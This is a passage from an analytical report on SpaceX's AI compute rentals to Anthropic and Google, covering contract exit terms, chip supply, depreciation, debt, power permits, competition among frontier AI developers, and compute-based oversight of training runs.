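| Google and the chip designer Broadcom | 5 gigawatts | From 2027 |
| Anthropic Direct | $125.2 billion of rent over five years | First agreements around September 30, 2026 |
| SpaceX, original contract | 0.46 to 0.65 gigawatts | Since May 2026 |

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at $542 billion or more. About $417 billion of that is for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, and the rest is for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031.

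Under Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. The rent averages $25 billion a year, about two thirds of the $37 billion a year that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX. Since long-term compute is cheaper, Anthropic Direct could replace more than two thirds of what SpaceX supplies. But data centers usually take about two years to build, so unless the partners had already started, much of this capacity won't be ready before late 2028. By then the SpaceX contracts will be close to expiring. The gigawatts from Amazon and Google are the bigger threat to the rental income in 2027.

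Anthropic could switch fairly easily. It has spent years building software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Forlini, so it wouldn't need to find another supplier of Nvidia GPUs.

Anthropic has already decided not to renew its rental of about 50,000 of SpaceX's older H200 chips. SpaceX is now asking $5 an hour for each, which would bring in about $180 million a month, or 6 percent of Anthropic's full fee. The loss is small, and SpaceX may well find another tenant.

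Anthropic will have a reason to keep the rest as long as its needs grow faster than its other suppliers can add capacity. Suppose it uses 4 gigawatts, 1 of them from SpaceX, and its other suppliers add 3 gigawatts over the next year. If its needs grow by half, to 6 gigawatts, it can drop SpaceX. If they double to 8, it will be 1 gigawatt short even if it keeps SpaceX's gigawatt. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter alone, so the second case is quite plausible, but its growth was already slowing.

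Google is more likely to leave on schedule, because it described its contract as a bridge until it had enough capacity of its own.

SpaceX could also end the rentals itself. Its prospectus warned that it might put resources into long-term projects even when another use would earn more in the short term. In October, Musk said SpaceX would build the world's most powerful training cluster, with 440,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, by the end of June 2027, and that it would help Grok a great deal, 金融界 reports. Rented at the price Google pays, those chips would earn about $44 billion a year, nearly as much as the Anthropic and Google contracts combined. SpaceX can build the cluster without taking chips from its tenants, but it would give up that possible rent by using the cluster for Grok.

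### Who else would rent the chips?

Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the exit clauses would let customers leave if cheaper compute became available. He questioned whether renting would become a permanent business for SpaceX. Sean Cray, an analyst at the credit rating company Moody's, thought other companies would probably want the capacity because AI developers were competing for it.

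SpaceX can replace a tenant that leaves for its own reasons while computing power is scarce. But if a tenant leaves because computing power has become plentiful, other tenants will have the same alternatives, and SpaceX will have to lower its price.

SpaceX has at least one smaller customer. ICT Business lists Reflection AI, a startup that develops models anyone can download, alongside Anthropic and Google. In July, SpaceX was also negotiating to supply the Pentagon with data center capacity for running AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the contract could be worth billions of dollars but was not final.

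A Pentagon contract would make SpaceX less dependent on its competitors, but a few billion dollars would not replace Anthropic's $37 billion a year. That income would not necessarily be more secure either. Federal agencies already provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, and SpaceX warned in its prospectus that the government can end contracts at its convenience and depends on Congress to fund them.

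The prospectus also warns that some AI developers renting compute may spend more cash than they take in and rely on outside investors to pay SpaceX. That passage is about their ability to pay and doesn't address whether SpaceX is helping them compete with Grok.

This risk has shrunk for Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion in its November listing. It hardly applies to Google but very likely applies to Reflection AI. The indirect effect could be larger, because OpenAI and other loss-making developers buy a lot of compute from other suppliers. If investors stopped funding them, those suppliers would have spare chips and start competing for SpaceX's tenants.

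### Can supply catch up with demand?

A JP Morgan analyst asked Musk in August whether SpaceX could keep charging premium prices. Musk answered that demand was outgrowing the supply of memory chips.

The supply of compute has actually grown much faster than his 20 percent figure for memory. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024:

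growth in one year = 2^(12/9) ≈ 2.5 times

When sales grow at a steady rate, total computing power in use grows at about the same rate. The table assumes that supply starts equal to demand and grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in demand | Supply as a share of demand after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Musk's figure) | 83% | 69% |
| 2.5 times | 100% | 100% |
| 2 times | 125% | 156% |

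If Musk is right about demand, the shortage will continue, but it will be much milder than his memory figure implies. If demand only doubles, which would be extraordinary in almost any other industry, the market will be heading for a large surplus within a year, though rents would fall and attract new users before the gap grew that wide. SpaceX's high rents depend on demand continuing to grow at a rate that very few markets have sustained for long.

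Epoch AI's figures also offer SpaceX some support, because growth in chip sales has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023.

By October, Musk was saying that electricity, cooling and buildings limited the industry more than chips did. If he is right, chip sales overstate the supply of computing power, because chips can't run without electricity. That would favor SpaceX, which builds power plants and cooling unusually fast. But it would also suggest that the chip shortage he described in August was easing.

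SpaceX could lose rental income to new competitors such as Meta, which expected to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion in 2026, mainly on AI data centers. In May, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders that the company could sell cloud computing if it had more capacity than it needed, according to Free Malaysia Today. By July, Meta was in early talks to rent compute to Anthropic, the customer SpaceX depends on.

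The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026), citing the New York Times, describes a two-year agreement worth more than $10 billion, paid monthly. The payments would be a little over $400 million a month, or about 13 percent of what Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX. *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta was building a cloud business to earn money from its AI spending. Meta would then compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google as well as SpaceX, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure* (2026).

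The talks had probably not led to a large deal by late October. Forlini's account of Anthropic's listing document lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX as compute suppliers, but not Meta.

Meta's interest still matters because a developer that starts renting out its chips can change the market quickly. Suppose developers want 110 units of compute and only 100 exist. One of them uses 10 units of its own and wants 5 more, then gives up on its model. Demand falls to 95, so a shortage of 10 becomes a surplus of 5 without anyone building a data center. SpaceX started renting out compute in much the same way, and other developers with disappointing models could follow.

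### How long does a chip last?

A chip's useful life affects both how long it can earn rent and how much profit its owner reports in the meantime. A working chip can be nearly worthless if newer ones do the same job for less than the old one costs to run.

Suppose a company buys $24 billion of GPUs and servers. They bring in $12 billion of rent a year and cost $2 billion a year to run. The company can spread the purchase price over three years or six:

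| | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly depreciation | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| Operating income, each of years 1 to 3 | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Operating income, each of years 4 to 6 | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| Total over six years | $36 billion | $36 billion |

The choice triples reported profit in the first three years without changing the cash the company receives. If the chips earn $12 billion a year for six years, total reported profit over that period is the same either way.

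But suppose nobody wants the chips after year three. The company that assumed they would last six years will have reported $18 billion of profit, and must then write off the remaining $12 billion of the purchase price. That leaves a profit of $6 billion, the same as it would have reported had it assumed a three-year life. By then, it may have borrowed a lot of money to buy more of the same chips.

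Companies disagree about how long servers remain useful. In 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster, while CoreWeave has used six years.

SpaceX had $23.85 billion of servers and networking equipment on its balance sheet when it filed for its listing, according to SpaceWar. If it was depreciating that equipment over six years, switching to three would add about $1 billion of depreciation a quarter. That would have turned the AI segment's third-quarter operating profit of $0.43 billion into a loss of more than $0.5 billion. The effect would be larger now because SpaceX has since bought many more chips.

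The blog Live in the Future calculates that the segment's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 will add $4.7 billion of depreciation a year if all the assets last five years. That estimate is somewhat too high, because buildings and power plants usually last longer than chips. Adding the third quarter by the same method raises the total to $8 billion a year. So a good part of the cost of SpaceX's expansion does not yet appear in its operating income.

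### Is SpaceX spending faster than it earns?

The AI segment is spending far more on new equipment than its business brings in. Adjusted EBITDA, despite its faults, is useful here because it approximates the money the segment has available before it buys equipment.

| AI segment, 2026, billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
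| Adjusted EBITDA | −0.6 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| Shortfall | 8.3 | 14.7 | 11.5 |

The shortfall was about $34.5 billion over nine months. It narrowed in the third quarter as rental income came in, but it will likely widen again in the fourth.

In August, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors to expect company-wide quarterly capital expenditure to stay close to the second quarter's $18.4 billion for the rest of the year. Gerut reports that it was $19.6 billion in the third quarter, but in October SpaceX forecast $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth. That would bring the year's total to between $83 billion and $88 billion, at least 1.6 times SpaceX's likely revenue.

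Investors had already worried about much smaller amounts. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) reports that AI spending in the second quarter was 47.5 percent above analysts' expectations and that the shares fell 14 percent after the results. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was spending at an annual rate of $73.5 billion, while analysts had expected $48.7 billion. The shares soon recovered somewhat. Their price matters for the data centers because SpaceX has raised most of its money by selling shares. If the price fell, it would have to sell more of them to raise the same amount.

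SpaceX has also begun to borrow heavily. In the second quarter it sold $25 billion of bonds at an average interest rate of 5.855 percent, partly to repay a $20 billion short-term loan. At their full rates, Anthropic and Google would pay enough rent in 11 days to cover a year's interest on the bonds, about $1.5 billion. SpaceX also had $100 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, so it was in no danger of running out of money soon.

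SpaceX's bonds run for an average of 11.7 years, but GPUs last perhaps three to six, and tenants can leave much sooner. The long term helps because SpaceX won't have to repay the bonds as soon as a tenant leaves. But it will still owe money for chips it has long since replaced, and it will need new money for the replacements.

Gerut cites a forecast that SpaceX's debt will rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The 2025 figure almost certainly includes more than borrowing, because it matches SpaceX's total liabilities at the end of that year, which also include obligations such as unpaid bills. SpaceX's borrowing stood at $29.1 billion in March 2026. The 2029 figure may therefore include other liabilities too, but most of such a large increase would probably have to be borrowing.

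Musk's plans would need even more money. In October he raised his forecast for the end of 2027 to about 13 gigawatts, from the upper half of 5 to 10. He expected to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and to add 10 during 2027. At the earlier estimate of $22.5 billion to $34.5 billion per gigawatt, those 10 gigawatts would cost $225 billion to $345 billion.

Analysts had expected the whole company to spend $197.4 billion in 2028, a year later. They made that forecast before Musk raised his target, but they evidently didn't expect him to build this much this soon. The $74 billion of data centers planned in Arizona and Texas would provide only about 2 to 3 gigawatts if that price includes the chips.

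SpaceX can pay for an expansion of this size only if new chips keep earning back their cost quickly or investors keep supplying money. If rents fell, the chips would take longer to earn back their cost, and investors would probably be less willing to lend.

SpaceX could slow its GPU purchases if that happened. When it went public, it had no long-term contracts with its chip suppliers and bought GPUs one order at a time. That makes it easier to stop buying, but it also means no supplier had guaranteed the chips for Musk's plan. In August he said only that SpaceX had an "understanding" with Nvidia that it would receive a large share of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027.

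According to the prospectus, SpaceX has multi-year contracts with outside cloud companies and must pay them even if it doesn't use the capacity. In a downturn, it could be paying for compute it doesn't need while its own customers are free to leave.

### Could SpaceX lose its power supply?

Free Malaysia Today reports that civil rights groups protested the dozens of natural gas turbines xAI installed in Memphis, saying they worsened air pollution in a mostly Black neighborhood. Gas turbines release nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Large turbines generally need an air pollution permit.

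The main legal risk concerns the turbines that SpaceX runs across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus II. Opponents have threatened or filed lawsuits accusing the company of running them without the required permits. SpaceX said in its June prospectus that it had since obtained the permits but couldn't predict how the cases would end. If a court canceled the permits or ordered SpaceX to stop using the turbines, the data centers would lose electricity they need to operate.

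Such an order would stop the income faster than any other threat, since tenants presumably won't pay for chips that have no power. If half of Anthropic's and Google's chips lost power, SpaceX would lose about $2 billion a month in rent. It also couldn't train Grok at its newest site.

No court seems to have ordered a shutdown so far. In October Musk said he was often spending four days a week in Memphis to get Colossus II running, and SpaceX still expected to add chips every month. The permits also make a shutdown less likely, because opponents would have to overturn them or persuade a judge that past violations justified one. A fine is more likely, and SpaceX could easily afford it.

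Finding power for the planned expansion may be harder than keeping the existing turbines. The prospectus lists gas prices, turbine supply and cooling water as possible limits, and each new site will need its own permits. In response, Musk wants to build far more power and cooling than SpaceX needs, adding 20 gigawatts in 2027 for 10 gigawatts of chips. When he described a similar target in August, he expected about a quarter of the projects to be late.

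Building spare power and cooling makes sense if SpaceX can do it cheaply. The first clusters at Colossus II cost $2.7 billion per gigawatt, almost certainly without the chips. At that price, 10 spare gigawatts of power and cooling would cost $27 billion, about as much as the chips for one gigawatt. At the industry's usual cost of around $11 billion per gigawatt, the spare capacity would cost $110 billion, and it would be cheaper to leave some chips idle until power is available.

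## What does this do to competition among frontier developers?

SpaceX's rentals have probably strengthened competition so far. They let Anthropic keep growing when its other large suppliers, which also compete with it, would not sell it as much compute as it wanted. The main risk comes in 2027, when SpaceX can take its chips back before many of Anthropic's replacements are ready, though it would give up a lot of money by doing so. Amazon, Google and Microsoft depend much less on Anthropic's payments, but they own shares in Anthropic and so have a reason to want it to succeed.

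### Who is at the frontier?

The three companies with models at the frontier in mid-November 2026 were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, again as measured by version 5 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Anthropic's best model came first and OpenAI's came second, with about 62 points. The score for Moonshot, one of several Chinese companies that let anyone download their models, is from late October.

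| Developer | Best model on the index | Distance from OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | ahead |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2 points behind |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16 points behind |
| SpaceX | Grok 4.7 | 27 points behind |

It is harder to tell how close Meta was to the lead in November, because neither its compute nor a favorable Axios article settles the question. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts Meta among the five largest frontier developers by compute, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division, but plenty of compute did not keep Grok near the lead. Axios credited Meta with a comeback in August, but the same article praised Grok, whose near-tie that month disappeared on newer, harder tests.

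Grok's fall shrank the leading group, but this is weak evidence of a lasting trend because Grok had dropped out once before and nearly returned within about a year.

Contracts for future compute are more clearly concentrated among a few companies. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) attributes $730.4 billion of signed contracts for AI computing power to OpenAI, $671.5 billion to Anthropic and $70.9 billion to Microsoft, the third-largest buyer. The count exaggerates the concentration because it leaves out the data centers that Google, Meta and SpaceX build for themselves and includes money that customers may never spend. Still, a new developer without its own data centers would have to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for capacity.

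### Who supplies, owns and competes with whom?

Most of Anthropic's large suppliers are also its shareholders, and several compete with it. The table below adds SpaceX to a comparison from Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026).

| Company | Invests in Anthropic | Supplies its compute | Sells Claude through its cloud | Builds competing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
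| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Indirectly, through its chips | No | Not at the frontier |
| SpaceX | None disclosed | Yes | No | Yes |

Google has the most complicated position. Besides everything in the table, it rents chips from SpaceX and invested in the company in 2015, when Google and the fund manager Fidelity paid $1 billion for just under 10 percent. If Google has kept its shares, it can profit from Claude's growth and SpaceX's rental income even when they come partly at Gemini's expense.

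Google and Amazon have tied some of their investment in Anthropic to its performance. In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Google can postpone some of that additional money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares and will provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity under their commercial agreements. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to keep buying from Amazon, even if another supplier offers a somewhat better price.

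Google and Amazon have little formal control over Anthropic in return. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Its agreements also limit Google to 14.99 percent of the company and Amazon to 12 percent, though each investor can waive its own limit. Their influence comes mostly from the chips and money that Anthropic needs.

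Chip suppliers finance Anthropic too. AMD agreed to sell Anthropic up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs and invest up to $5 billion in the company, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. Broadcom, which leases Google-designed chips to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion of the rent as debt instead of cash. The debt normally carries 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the balance every quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years.

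### What has Anthropic promised to pay?

The largest commitments in Anthropic's listing documents are below. The Google Cloud figure is from the November 2 amendment, which raised it from $114.5 billion.

| Supplier | Amount | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases |
| Google Cloud | $121.3 billion | Minimum, through July 2033 |
| SpaceX | $120.5 billion | Maximum, over terms into 2029 |
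| Amazon | $110.0 billion | Minimum, through April 2036 |
| Nscale and Lambda | $86 billion | Maximum, partly dependent on financing and buildings |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Minimum, through mid-2033 |
| Several suppliers of Google's chips | $125 billion to $150 billion | Estimate, for delivery between 2028 and 2031 |

Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google Cloud binds it much more tightly than its maximum with SpaceX. If Anthropic spent only $100 billion with Google Cloud by July 2033, it would still owe roughly another $21.3 billion. It can leave the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them, though it can also drop Microsoft capacity that never arrives. Anthropic can stop paying SpaceX long before it reaches the $120.5 billion maximum.

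Journalists have published very different totals for these commitments. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the contracts at $800 billion, for example, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) uses the November 10 version of the filing. The totals differ because they cover different dates and different kinds of promise:

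| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus the estimate for Google's chips |
| About $750 billion | Parekh | $450 billion of cloud contracts, over $160 billion of Broadcom leases and up to $150 billion still in negotiation |
| About $800 billion | Downing | Probably the individual contracts added together |
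| $895.4 billion | Sean | All purchase and lease obligations in the November 2 amendment |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, in the November 10 amendment |

The $750 billion figure comes from the Wall Street Journal's report on a draft of the filing. The cloud suppliers Parekh names from the draft account for $338 billion of the $450 billion in cloud contracts. The SpaceX agreements probably make up most of the remaining $112 billion.

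The table of suppliers totals between $762 billion and $787 billion with the October figure for Google, close to Downing's $800 billion. Without the estimate for Google's chips, the total is $637 billion. Forlini's $417 billion must therefore leave out some large contracts, perhaps because Anthropic signed or changed them after June.

The $900.9 billion total is the most complete, but it is also the one Anthropic is least certain to owe in full. It includes $451.2 billion for leases that had not started by the end of September, according to AIStockWire, and some depend on the landlord getting permits or financing. Anthropic expects about half of the $900.9 billion to fall due after 2030. The most important figure for competition is the $276.2 billion in minimum payments that Anthropic owes to three companies that build competing models.

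### Could a supplier hold back a competitor?

A supplier that competes with its customer might refuse to sell it capacity. This makes financial sense only if:

profit on customers won from the competitor > rental profit lost

SpaceX would struggle to gain by refusing to rent computing power to Anthropic. If the refusal cut Anthropic's revenue by a third, Anthropic would lose $1.9 billion a month at the third-quarter rate. Even if all of that revenue went to Grok, it would be less than the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX. Most of the customers Anthropic lost would probably choose OpenAI or Google, whose models are much better than Grok. If Grok won a tenth of the lost revenue, it would gain only $0.19 billion a month.

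This example assumes that the chips would sit idle if SpaceX refused Anthropic. SpaceX told the SEC in June that it could easily rent them to someone else, and if that were still true, refusing would cost it much less. But the new tenant would most likely be another AI developer, so SpaceX would weaken one competitor by strengthening another. Axios reported that Musk was also suing OpenAI when he made the Anthropic deal, which makes it even less likely that he would want to send OpenAI more customers.

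Anthropic's payments are also far more important to SpaceX than to the three big cloud companies. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compares Anthropic's average yearly commitment with each of these companies' revenue:

| Supplier | Yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

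On this measure, the three cloud companies could more easily afford to refuse Anthropic capacity, but their investments in Anthropic give them a reason not to. Amazon valued its stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. If refusing capacity reduced the stake's value by 1 percent, Amazon would lose $2.4 billion on paper.

Some evidence suggests that the cloud companies have held back capacity. Parekh reports that Anthropic wrote in its draft filing that it had sought more capacity than its big cloud partners would provide and that they increasingly saw it as a competitor. It also warned investors that these suppliers could put their own compute needs first. But a shortage explains the refusals about as well as rivalry does, because Google itself was so short of compute that it rented some from SpaceX.

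#### Can SpaceX withdraw its chips?

Once the locked periods end in early 2027, SpaceX can withdraw the chips on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX wrote in its reply to the SEC that either side could end the agreement this way "without adverse contractual consequences".

A withdrawal in the spring of 2027 would come at a bad time for Anthropic. About $213.8 billion of its other commitments are conditional, for instance on a supplier's financing, or can be canceled. Cape Fear Advisors finds that Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027, which suggests that most of this capacity won't be running before then. Under its firmer long-term contracts, Anthropic expects to pay suppliers about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. A full year of rent to SpaceX would be about $37 billion, or 45 percent of the two amounts combined.

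SpaceX's share of the actual computing would be smaller, because it charges more than the long-term suppliers. But if SpaceX withdrew its capacity, Anthropic would still have to replace a large part of its computing power within three months or limit customers' use of Claude, as it did in the spring of 2026. SpaceX probably won't withdraw while Anthropic pays so much, but the danger would grow if Grok improved enough to make good use of the chips.

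#### Price and information

SpaceX is more likely to use the notice clause to raise its price. Anthropic would then have to pay more or find other chips within 90 days. A 10 percent increase would cost Anthropic about $930 million a quarter, more than its operating loss in the third quarter.

However, high prices alone don't show that SpaceX is trying to hurt its competitors. Google pays about the market rate for new GPUs, and in the autumn small customers were paying SpaceX more per GPU than Google was. A company renting out GPUs with no AI model of its own would also charge as much as it could during a shortage.

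As Anthropic's supplier, SpaceX can also learn things that other competitors don't know. It can see how many chips Anthropic uses, how much power they draw and how much information moves between them, without reading Anthropic's data. Large training runs typically keep thousands of chips working in step for weeks, while the demand for answers rises and falls with users' working hours. SpaceX could therefore probably tell if Anthropic were training a large model in Memphis, and might guess when it would be ready, but it would not learn how to build the same model.

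A supplier can also tell from a developer's requests for capacity roughly how fast the developer expects to grow. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs, which they could use in their own plans. SpaceX is in a similar position, and Musk has spoken publicly about how much more computing power its customers may want to rent.

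This information could help SpaceX time a release or negotiate a higher rent, but it can't do much to fix Grok. It would be more valuable to Google or another company whose models are already close to Anthropic's.

### How renting can help competition

Renting lets a developer grow without first building data centers. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*), or about 3 percent of its revenue. SpaceX's AI segment spent $23.5 billion on long-lasting assets in the same six months and still had a much weaker model. If developers had to own their chips, only companies that could raise that kind of money years in advance could compete at the frontier.

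Short-term rentals are especially useful to Anthropic because it plans its capacity cautiously. Amodei told the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, EconoTimes reports, which actual growth should exceed about nine times in ten. This protects Anthropic from going bankrupt over unused chips, but the company will usually run short unless it can get more compute quickly.

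SpaceX gave Anthropic a large supplier outside the three big cloud companies. The market research company IDC (2026) notes that Anthropic chose SpaceX over neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius to get a larger, more concentrated block of capacity. If Amazon asked $12 per GPU-hour, for example, and Anthropic had no alternative, Anthropic would have to pay or turn customers away. If SpaceX offered similar chips for $11, Amazon would have to come close to that price or lose the business.

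The benefit was clearest in May, when SpaceX rented out chips that Grok wasn't using, which added to the supply available to other developers. Since then SpaceX has bought many more chips from Nvidia, which could have sold them to other data center owners. These purchases add to the supply only if SpaceX gets the chips running sooner than another buyer would have. It often does, because it builds quickly.

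Smaller developers gain less from this shift. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of lenders' losses if Anthropic or its data center partner Fluidstack stops paying. That makes it cheaper to finance Anthropic's capacity. A startup without such backers would have to pay more or accept less capacity. Renting has helped Anthropic stay independent of any one cloud company, but it has not made it easy for a fourth or fifth company to reach the frontier.

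### What have competition authorities done?

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of two other large cloud companies, Amazon and Google, with Anthropic. The staff found that some agreements required the AI developer to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. They warned that the partnerships could limit other developers' access to compute and skilled workers, make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information.

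The report describes possible harms and does not accuse any company of breaking the law. It came out more than a year before SpaceX began renting computing power to Anthropic. Its concerns about access and information also apply to SpaceX, but SpaceX has no disclosed stake in Anthropic, and its contracts are much easier to leave.

Other authorities have mostly left the investments alone. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024 and decided that neither qualified for a merger investigation. That year, the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, in its case over Google's search monopoly. The department dropped that demand in March 2025, after Anthropic argued that a forced sale would hurt its ability to compete.

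No competition authority seems to have publicly challenged SpaceX's rental contracts, perhaps partly because they don't fit merger review well. US companies generally have to notify the authorities before buying a large amount of voting shares, but a company that rents chips doesn't buy any shares, and Anthropic's investors mostly hold non-voting shares. The authorities can still act against a contract or investment that harms competition, but the companies don't need their approval beforehand.

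In the newest antitrust dispute, AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over public statements about slowing down AI development together, which the users call an illegal agreement not to compete, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so they could coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors.

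The rentals could make such coordination easier. A private agreement to slow down is hard to maintain if each company can secretly break it. A company that hosts its competitor's chips has a better chance of noticing a large training run, and it can threaten to end the rental. This could equally help companies keep a promise made for safety or avoid competing.

### Could compute providers help enforce rules on training?

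Some researchers want governments to use this position deliberately. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because large data centers are hard to hide, inspectors can count chips, governments can keep chips from anyone who breaks the rules, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that compute providers keep records of large customers, check what those customers report about their training runs, and cut off any that break the law.

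Suppose a law requires safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. A provider could estimate how quickly a customer might reach it. The calculation below uses the 325,000 GPUs in Anthropic's original contract and assumes that each can perform 10^15 operations a second, with 40 percent utilization:

10^26 ÷ (325,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 770,000 seconds, or about 9 days

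SpaceX would therefore know that Anthropic had enough compute to cross the threshold in less than two weeks. A regulator could then ask Anthropic what it had used the chips for and compare its answer with SpaceX's records of power and network traffic. This would take far fewer inspectors than watching every AI company, because there are only four or five large providers to check.

The records alone would not settle the matter. The same GPUs could perform as many operations answering customers' questions, which the law in this example would not cover. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to tell apart from that work, because the model produces a huge number of answers during training. A developer could also divide its work among several providers. If Anthropic spread a run of 2 × 10^26 operations evenly over four of them, each would see only half the threshold, so the regulator would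 have to combine their records.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. And the approach depends on governments agreeing on rules, since a developer could otherwise rent chips in another country. In January 2024, the United States proposed that its cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those that train very large models. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement a year later.

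Google and SpaceX train their models in their own data centers, so no outside provider could report on them. Rules that relied on providers to report on their customers would therefore put Anthropic under closer watch than Google and SpaceX, unless government inspectors also visited companies that own their chips.

SpaceX would have particularly strong conflicts of interest as an enforcer. It would have a legal reason to examine a competitor's work, but would risk losing more than a third of its revenue if it reported that competitor and had to cut off service. It would be safer for SpaceX to send basic usage records to a regulator and let the government investigate and decide whether to stop service.
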